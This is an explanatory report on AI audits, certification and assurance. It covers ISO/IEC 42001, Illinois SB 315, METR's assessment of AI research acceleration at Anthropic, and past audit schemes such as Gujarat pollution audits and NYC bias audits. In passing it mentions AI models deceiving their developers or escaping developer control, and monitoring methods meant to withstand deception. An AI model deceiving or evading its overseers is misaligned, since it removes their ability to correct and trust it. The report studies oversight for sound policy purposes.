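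| Approach | Whose risk | What the check examines | Who sets the pass mark | Who checks | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | People, organisations, society and the environment | The organisation's process and its AI systems | The organisation, unless a law or sector rule does | The organisation, with outside assessors if it wants them | The organisation's own records |
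| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation, with a separate assessment of effects on people and society | The management system | ISO and the IEC for the management system, the organisation for its AI systems | A certification body | A certificate for the organisation |
| UK roadmap | Whatever risks the customer asks about | The assurer's skills first; the customer decides what the assurer examines | A future professional scheme for assurers, the customer and assurer for AI systems | An assurance firm | A report to the customer and, later, a certificate for the professional |
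| Singapore's pilot | The organisation using the application and the people it affects | The whole application | The organisation using it, with advice from the tester | A specialist testing firm | Test results and a published case study |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | People's health, safety and fundamental rights | The AI system and the provider's quality management | Mostly the provider, within the Act's requirements | The provider or a notified body, depending on the system | A CE mark, plus a certificate if a notified body is involved |

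## What an auditor examines under each approach

When a developer advertises that an outside firm "audited" its X-ray tool, the firm may have examined how the developer runs its business, checked whether the developer followed its own published rules, or counted how many urgent cases the tool misses. A hospital needs to find out which, because each kind of audit uses different criteria and evidence.

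### Auditing how the developer runs its business

The criteria for auditing an AI management system usually come from ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor begins with documents, such as the AI policy, the developer's internal audits and the minutes of the meetings where managers discussed them. On a later visit, the auditor picks a few products and follows each one's records from the first risk assessment to the latest complaint. The auditor also talks to staff, since people don't always follow the written procedure. For example, if the test plan requires two radiologists to label every X-ray, the auditor can ask one of them how the labelling works and then look for both sets of labels.

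This requires access to records and people, but the auditor doesn't need to run the tool. The auditor's report lists the places where the developer departs from the standard, which certifiers call nonconformities. The developer must correct a major nonconformity before receiving the certificate, but normally needs only a plan to correct a minor one. The certificate states that the developer's management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 for a named set of activities. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates that cover model development.

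Suppose the X-ray developer asks hospitals to report misses and logs every report, but the log is empty. The auditor finds the log, the person who keeps it and the monthly meeting that reviews it, all in order. The log would look the same whether the tool missed nobody or 60 people a year, because a missed case shows up only as a patient who waited too long, and few hospitals would trace the delay back to the ranking.

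An audit of records also has trouble with work that people approve without understanding. Bodkin and colleagues write that AI already produces at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't address what staff understand. They propose "comprehension audits", which resemble a thesis defence. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depends on it until they can.

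An engineer at the X-ray developer who signed off on an AI-written change to the image software might have to explain how the change handles a blurred X-ray. The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects left fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew, which suggests they paid less attention but doesn't measure how well they understood the code.

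### Auditing whether the developer kept its own rules

Suppose the X-ray developer publishes a framework with three rules. No version goes on sale until it passes a test on 149 urgent X-rays without a miss. Two named managers sign each release. A radiologist reviews every reported miss within 14 days. These rules become the auditor's criteria, whether or not they are good.

The auditor needs the release records, the test results behind them and the log of reported misses, with its original timestamps so that nobody can change the dates before the visit. If the developer released 12 versions during the year, the auditor can check all of them, but there may be more reports of misses. If hospitals reported 60 misses and the radiologist reviewed six of them late, an auditor who draws ten reports at random has a 32% chance of seeing no late review. Drawing 20 reduces this to 8%.

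When an auditor finds a late review, they have to judge whether the delay matters. A review that took 15 days probably doesn't matter, but one that took six months while the same fault delayed other patients probably does.

An accountant who gives reasonable assurance would then conclude that the developer complied with its framework "in all material respects" during the stated year. This opinion covers only the rules in the framework. If none of them deals with outages, the tool could stop working all night, leaving urgent X-rays unranked, and the accountant could still truthfully give this opinion.

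### Testing the tool against a fixed limit

The hospital can supply its own criteria for testing the tool. The test must show with 95% confidence that version 3 misses at most 2% of urgent cases, and two radiologists decide which cases are urgent. The tester fixes the plan in advance, for example that version 3 passes if it misses no more than one of 236 urgent cases.

The tester has to find those cases by drawing at random from all the X-rays the hospital takes, and needs about 23,600 X-rays to get 236 urgent ones. Most urgent cases are in the urgent queue, but a test using only that queue would find no misses however bad the tool was, because the tool ranked every X-ray there as urgent. The radiologists also have to label each X-ray before they see the tool's ranking. The tester needs the tool's output for every X-ray in the sample but doesn't have to interview anyone at the developer.

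A typical conclusion would be that version 3 missed one of 236 urgent X-rays drawn from this hospital, which supports the 2% claim with 95% confidence. This conclusion doesn't cover what the hospital does with the ranking. If the result pleased the radiologists so much that they started reading the ordinary queue less often, the patients whom the tool misses would wait longer and more of them would come to serious harm, but the test result would be the same.

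A hospital that can afford only one of these engagements should still buy the test, because it is the only one that measures the miss rate. The two audits matter more after the sale, when the developer changes the tool and the test result goes out of date.

### Auditors inside the company

Much of the checking happens before any outsider arrives. Large companies often organise it according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors published in its present form in 2020. The first line is the people who make and sell the product and manage its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, security or compliance, who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which manages none of the risks and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines.

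At the X-ray developer, an engineer chooses the tool's cut-off. A risk manager sets the rules for testing it and can object to the result. An internal auditor checks whether both did their jobs and reports to the board. The auditor shouldn't help choose the cut-off, because they would later have to report on their own decision. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates risk ownership from risk assurance for much the same reason.

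Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2025) that frontier developers should have internal auditors. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone noticing, and the risks are hard to assess, so a developer's risk management methods may be failing without the board knowing. Internal auditors could find the practices that don't work and give the board a more accurate picture of the risk. Staff could also raise concerns with them instead of going through their own chain of command.

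Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on individual auditors recognising bad practice. The last problem seems the most serious for frontier AI. An internal auditor at the X-ray developer can look up how many cases a test needs, but there is no standard method for measuring whether a model would deceive its developer. The auditor is also an employee, and the public doesn't normally see the report.

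### Illinois requires an outside audit

California's SB 53, from 2025, and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. Neither law requires an independent audit of compliance, as the law firm Cooley points out. Illinois added an audit requirement in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and was the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

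The Illinois law's audit duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it almost certainly doesn't apply to the X-ray developer. The law covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model could do this, for example, by helping someone make a biological weapon or by getting out of its developer's control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the disclosure and whistleblower duties start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties a year later.

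Each company must then hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's provisions on frameworks. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models.

The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. In return, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Auditors normally keep working papers so that a colleague or regulator can check their reasoning. That becomes difficult if they have to leave their notes with the developer.

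The report must state whether the developer "has substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has made senior people responsible and given them real power. An auditor who found that the head of risk couldn't delay a release would therefore have good reason to report it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive a redacted copy.

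The Act doesn't define "substantially". If a company promised 20 tests of a new model and ran 19, the auditor would have to decide whether the missing one was important. A company that breaks its own framework, or fails to get an audit, risks a fine of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that, which is modest by the industry's standards. Only the Attorney General can bring a case.

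### Can a weak framework pass?

An obvious objection is that developers choose the rules they are audited against. Suppose two developers of X-ray tools had to undergo an audit like the one in Illinois. One promises a miss rate of at most 1%, and its monitoring finds 1.5%. The other promises 5% and finds 4%. The auditor reports a deviation only at the first developer, even though its tool is better. At the hospital, the first tool would seriously harm seven or eight patients a year, and the second would harm 20. When a law also penalises broken promises, lawyers will probably advise developers to promise less.

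Supporters of the law can reply that it also sets requirements for what the framework contains. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the measures a company takes in response, outside assessments, protection against theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. A framework that ignored theft would not comply, even if the developer followed everything in it. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can't weaken its rules quietly.

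This answers the worry about an empty framework well but is less convincing about a lenient one. A developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The Illinois General Assembly required developers to have thresholds but did not say how high they may be. The auditor can recommend better policies and processes for ensuring compliance, a narrower task than recommending a stricter threshold.

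Minimum thresholds would be hard to write into law today. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are also far from settled. Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature.

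The Illinois auditor can also look beyond the developer's own rules. The same part of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. To check compliance, an auditor would have to compare the company's public statements with its internal documents.

### Who may audit, and how deeply

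Illinois requires auditors to be competent but doesn't set up a list of approved ones. AB 1405, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in California in 2025, proposed a state registry. AI auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before doing work the bill covers, and members of the public could report misconduct. The registry would help buyers identify auditors, but an auditor could enrol without knowing, for example, how many urgent X-rays a test needs. California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so the registry would not by itself make frontier companies bring in an auditor.

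AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, has a checklist for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Bodkin and colleagues object that it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluator of the X-ray tool could satisfy the checklist without meeting anyone who had worked on the tool.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which depend on how deeply the auditor looks and how far it has to trust the developer:

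| Level | What the auditor does | What this might mean for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Examines particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the developer provides | Runs version 3 on labelled X-rays and reads the developer's test report |
| AAL-2 | Spends months with deep access to the company's systems, governance, risk management, safety and security, and interviews staff | Also asks the engineers how they chose the cut-off and whether anyone objected |
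| AAL-3 | Seeks stronger evidence that the developer isn't hiding anything important | Also searches the original training records for the test X-rays |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Verifies continuously, with methods meant to withstand deception | Also confirms, week after week, that hospitals are running the version it tested |

AAL-1 and the lower of the accountants' two levels are both called "limited assurance", but they differ in scope. An accountant can give either level of assurance on a narrow claim, such as a single miss rate, while the AI Assurance Levels also rise with how much of the company the auditor examines. A one-off laboratory test did not catch Volkswagen's cheating on emissions, which shows why someone might want the highest level, AAL-4. But AAL-4 would be excessive for most products, and nobody can yet provide it for a frontier developer.

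### When METR checked Anthropic's judgement

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has tested a developer's own judgement about risk, rather than only its compliance with a policy, by examining how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the automation of research by AI is a plausible cause.

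Anthropic makes this judgement in its published risk reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and other weaknesses.

For its next assessment, METR got much more access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave it internal training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and time with researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The assessment came close to AAL-2 in depth, but it covered one question rather than the company's whole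 system of governance and security. METR also neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

The access let METR compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the research speed-up below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea than "less than two".

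METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had written a report and reviewed its thresholds could have missed this disagreement.

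In its own estimate, published on 5 November, METR said Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. The main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October.

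In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models' scores could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Including scores from unreleased internal models made a lasting acceleration the more plausible explanation.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and describe in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore knows where the gaps are but has to trust METR about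 the missing evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR also did a lighter review of the August report's section on misaligned models, under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. Readers can therefore see the whole argument, but the reviewers had much less evidence. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) presents outside evaluators as a partial answer to this trade-off, because they can share their conclusions after examining material that the company is unwilling to publish.

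The evaluators didn't all agree about the speed-up either. METR attributed the estimate of about twice the old rate to most of the team, and Anthropic's staff did not reach a consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read the published assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

This disagreement is partly about who has to prove what. The hospital treats the X-ray tool as unproven until a test shows, with 95% confidence, that it misses no more than 2% of urgent cases. METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic would fail if it had to show in the same way that the factor was below two, and critics would fail if they had to show that it was above two. The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with a period that may have included a slow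 stretch for Anthropic, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. An auditor needs the burden of proof and the baseline settled in advance to report whether a developer has crossed such a threshold.

Cotra reports that in the first week of November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the policy counts both expected and observed progress, the company could decide it had met the threshold without determining whether the current figure was above two.

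## What past audit and certification schemes achieved

Nobody yet knows whether audits make AI systems safer. Other fields have used outside checks for much longer, and researchers have sometimes compared what an audit or certificate implied with what was actually happening.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known reason to expect little from such checks. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditing shifts from examining the work itself to examining the systems an organisation uses to control it. Results are expensive to measure and often disputed, while procedures leave records auditors can inspect in a few days. Organisations learn to keep the records auditors want, and people feel reassured whether or not the work has improved. If this happened to X-ray triage, auditors would confirm that the developer had a procedure for counting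 missed cases, but nobody would check the count.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year to measure the pollution in their smoke and waste water. The auditors needed relevant degrees, and the state recertified them every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports.

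*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied plants that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Most of them made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, which suggests that some auditors didn't take all the pollution readings.

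The two-year trial covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the old arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the rest and paid them a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

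Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced such false reports by about 80%.

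Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their honesty apparently depended more on who paid them and who checked their work than on their character or skill. These auditors already had qualifications and licences, so Britain's plan to start by certifying AI assurance professionals may not be enough to make their reports truthful.

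The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, although a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. This is partly because an honest report gave owners a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

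Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat readings, because they introduced all three together. The auditors' reported readings rose sharply when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The benefits might shrink over time, for example if the people who repeat the readings started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the trial, reported that Gujarat's regulator was changing its rules in response.

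Much of this could work for the X-ray tool, because a second team can repeat a test of its miss rate. A health authority could assign the testers, pay them from a levy on developers, and have other radiologists relabel the X-rays in a random fifth of the tests. If a tester falsified five reports, the authority would have a 67% chance of rechecking at least one of them.

A hospital could also treat a low price as a warning, since a tester whose fee wouldn't cover the radiologists' time has probably left out part of the test. A test on 236 urgent cases requires two radiologists to label about 23,600 X-rays each, which takes them nearly 800 hours in total at one X-ray a minute.

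Gujarat's reform would be harder to copy for frontier AI. Catastrophic risk has no standard measurement that a second team could repeat, few people are qualified to audit these companies, and each auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complicated settings like this. Under SB 315 in Illinois, an auditor may still hope that the company it audits will hire it again the next year, as under Gujarat's old arrangement.

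### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

In the early 2000s, websites could pay up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of its kind. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether the seal told customers anything useful by comparing certified sites with about half a million other popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and looked for junk mail, spyware and scams. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, also examined a stricter seal called BBBOnLine:

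| Group of websites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The later journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reports the same result. Sites that offer downloads or sign-up forms have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, but the TRUSTe sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites of that kind.

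The explanation is self-selection. A famous, honest shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dishonest site has much more to gain. If both can get the seal for the same fee and with little checking, dishonest sites will be keener to apply. A seal should make a sensible customer more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

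In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so the seal should have made customers more cautious.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites said about themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a site to change anything. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years.

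TRUSTe (2006) rejected these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change its website, policies or practices first. Its seal also covered less than SiteAdvisor's tests. For example, SiteAdvisor would rate a site badly for sending its users hundreds of emails a week, which TRUSTe's rules allowed. Edelman replied that customers treat a seal as a general sign of good behaviour, whatever the rules behind it. TRUSTe's defence doesn't refute the main result either, because certification could improve the sites that applied and still leave them worse, on average, than the sites that didn't.

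BBBOnLine examined its applicants more closely, partly through local offices. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, though the numbers are too small to rule out luck. The closer checks also led to a backlog of applicants, and the programme eventually stopped accepting new ones.

Voluntary AI certificates could disproportionately attract developers of worse tools in the same way. Suppose 100 developers each sell a triage tool. Ninety of the tools miss 0.5% of urgent cases and ten miss 5%. A certifier accepts anyone who describes a sensible procedure, and 18 developers of the better tools and six developers of the worse ones apply and are accepted. A quarter of the certified tools then miss 5% of urgent cases, compared with one in 19 of the uncertified tools.

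If the certifier instead required each tool to catch all 149 urgent cases in a test, a bad tool would pass about once in 2,000 attempts. Eight or nine of the good tools would pass, and almost certainly none of the bad ones, though their developers would be just as keen to apply.

### Environmental management certificates

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Its certificate covers how an organisation manages its effect on the environment, but sets no limit on how much the organisation pollutes. One would expect from Power's argument that such a certificate does little to reduce pollution.

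Potoski and Prakash (2005), by contrast, concluded from a study of nearly 3,700 American sites regulated under the Clean Air Act that certified sites complied with the law better than they would have without certification. Well-run sites may be more likely to seek a certificate, so Potoski and Prakash adjusted for each site's past record and other signs of self-selection. These adjustments are less convincing than the random assignment in Gujarat, because an unmeasured difference, such as a conscientious manager, could still explain part of the result.

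Other studies were less favourable, and some found no such benefit. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied American manufacturers of transport equipment and suggested that governments might reduce pollution by encouraging large firms to adopt the standard. Their working paper, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, reports that certification reduced on-site toxic releases only at the 10% of factories that released the most, and did not reduce off-site releases.

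The results are mixed partly because some certified firms don't follow their own procedures. In 2007, the management researcher Olivier Boiral published case studies of nine certified Canadian organisations. He found that their daily practices often had little to do with the written system, which served largely to satisfy outsiders. Because the standard is flexible and audits are limited, a firm that only wants the certificate can get the same one as a firm that uses the standard to organise real improvements. An average across all certified firms includes both kinds.

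The favourable American result may not carry over to AI. The government had already limited what those sites could emit and kept records of violations, so a management system gave each site an orderly way to meet those limits. An AI developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate usually sets its own limits. If a regulator required triage tools to miss no more than 2% of urgent cases and checked compliance, a certified management system might well help a developer stay within the limit.

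### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. These risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to elections, and gender-based violence (Dahlgren and Wagner, 2025). Article 37 requires each provider to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check its compliance. Of the schemes that already publish results, this one is probably the closest to an audit of AI risk management.

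Nineteen providers published their first reports at the end of 2024. According to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, the overall opinion was negative for 18 of them. One failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative. When the accounting firm KPMG (2026) counted the conclusions on separate obligations, only 11% were negative in the first year. In the second year, the negative share fell to 6% and the positive share rose from 72% to 79%.

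Some of that improvement may be real. An auditor whose opinion isn't positive has to recommend changes, so most platforms began the second year with a list of problems to fix. But every large platform had to have an audit, so there is no comparison group like the one in Gujarat. The figures would also improve if platforms set themselves easier benchmarks or learned what their auditors wanted to see.

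The results differ for Articles 34 and 35, which require providers to assess and reduce risks to society. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that most first-year opinions on these duties were positive, some with comments. Only X received negative opinions. Four other opinions were disclaimers, in which the auditor declined to reach a conclusion because the Commission was already investigating the provider.

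Auditors checked whether each platform had a documented process for assessing risks, had linked those risks to measures, and had paperwork that broadly matched the Act. This is very close to what Power described. A platform could pass such an audit even if its measures had no effect on how much illegal content its users saw.

KPMG found, however, that the same auditors mostly used substantive testing, which means examining the thing itself rather than paperwork about it, or combined it with tests of the company's controls. Some of the Act's duties are specific enough to test this way. For example, platforms have to keep a public archive of their advertisements, so an auditor can check whether a particular advertisement is there. No comparable test exists for whether a platform has reduced its risk to elections enough, because the Act doesn't define what counts as enough.

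The missing definition has led to a dispute over benchmarks. Under the European Commission's rules for these audits, the platform supplies the benchmarks for its own compliance. An auditor with reservations about these benchmarks can still give a "positive with comments" opinion. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) considers it useful that some platforms disclosed their benchmarks, because outsiders can then at least criticise them.

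In 2023 CERRE, a Brussels think tank, called for shared benchmarks for good risk reduction. These are difficult to set mainly because an encyclopedia, a clothes shop and a video app create different risks. Dahlgren and Wagner discuss qualitative as well as quantitative methods for auditing them, and a count of deleted posts would be little help in judging whether a platform had distorted an election.

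Regulators could compare platforms that face the same risk and ask the weaker ones why they can't match the best. CERRE hoped that the published reports would allow such comparisons, but found that most lacked detail and their structures differed too much. A common reporting format would be an easy first step, and AI regulators could require one before the first audits.

### Bias audits in New York

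Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools' results each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

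The main problem with this law is that it sets no minimum ratio, not the drift that Power described. Employers that publish ratios of 0.75 and 0.3 both comply, although either might face a separate claim under discrimination law. The city was relying on publicity to make employers improve.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used the tools it covers, and employers have wide discretion to decide that it doesn't apply to them.

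Much of that discretion comes from how the law defines a covered tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that gives slightly more weight to an interview than to the tool's score can conclude that it doesn't need an audit. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is exempt or is ignoring the law. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, called the law "absolutely toothless" in comments to SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals.

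The audits that employers did publish are hard to use. Gerchick, Gutierrez, Metaxa and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find from the law's first 16 months, and had great difficulty locating and archiving them and extracting the figures. Job applicants are unlikely to do this work before deciding where to apply. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear.

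In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which was responsible for enforcement, mostly waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

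The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the quality of the audit or the independence of the auditor. The department had hardly used the city's own technology experts and, according to DLA Piper, had not followed its formal procedure for such reviews.

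The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology experts and track when each annual audit was due. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Like the X-ray developer's empty log of missed cases, the department's lack of evidence offers little reassurance, because a rejected applicant may never learn that a tool was involved.

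Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told businesses to expect more aggressive action generally from the department, which has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. Employers that skip their audits could face fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Even perfect enforcement would only ensure that every covered employer published its ratios. Under Local Law 144, an employer could keep using a tool that selected women at half the rate of men, as long as it had the tool audited again the next year.

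## How risk records count in negligence and product liability

A patient who is seriously harmed because the triage tool ranked an urgent X-ray as ordinary can sue the company, which may also face fines. The patient's lawyers will ask for the risk register, the test results and the minutes of any meeting where people discussed them. How much each record matters depends on what the patient has to prove.

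### Fault and defect

In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the hospital or developer behaved reasonably, while in a product liability claim it asks whether the tool was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must judge this objectively, by what the public at large may expect. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable without fault, so it can't avoid liability by showing that it worked carefully.

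Risk management records are mainly evidence about fault. They show who identified a hazard and when, which measures they considered, and why they rejected some. The best evidence about a defect comes from the tool itself. Suppose the hospital finds 60 misses among 2,000 urgent cases in a year. If the tool's true miss rate were 2%, the chance of 60 or more misses would be less than 0.2%, so the true rate is almost certainly higher, whether or not anyone was careless.

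Some records count in both kinds of claim. If the developer saw a miss rate of 3% before the sale and still advertised 2%, the test report is evidence of both fault and defect. The advertisement is also relevant to defect, because courts consider how a manufacturer presents its product when they decide how safe people may expect it to be. But the developer can't avoid liability just by printing a higher miss rate in the instructions, because according to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

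### The price of a second reader

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was on board. On Hand's test, someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. Most precautions make an accident less likely without ruling it out, so the useful comparison is between the burden and the expected loss the precaution avoids.

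The second reader costs the hospital €600,000 a year and prevents six serious harms. If each harm costs the patient €150,000 in treatment, lost earnings and suffering, the reader prevents €900,000 in losses. Not hiring one therefore looks negligent. By the same test, the hospital could reasonably refuse a third reader, who would prevent only €360,000 in losses.

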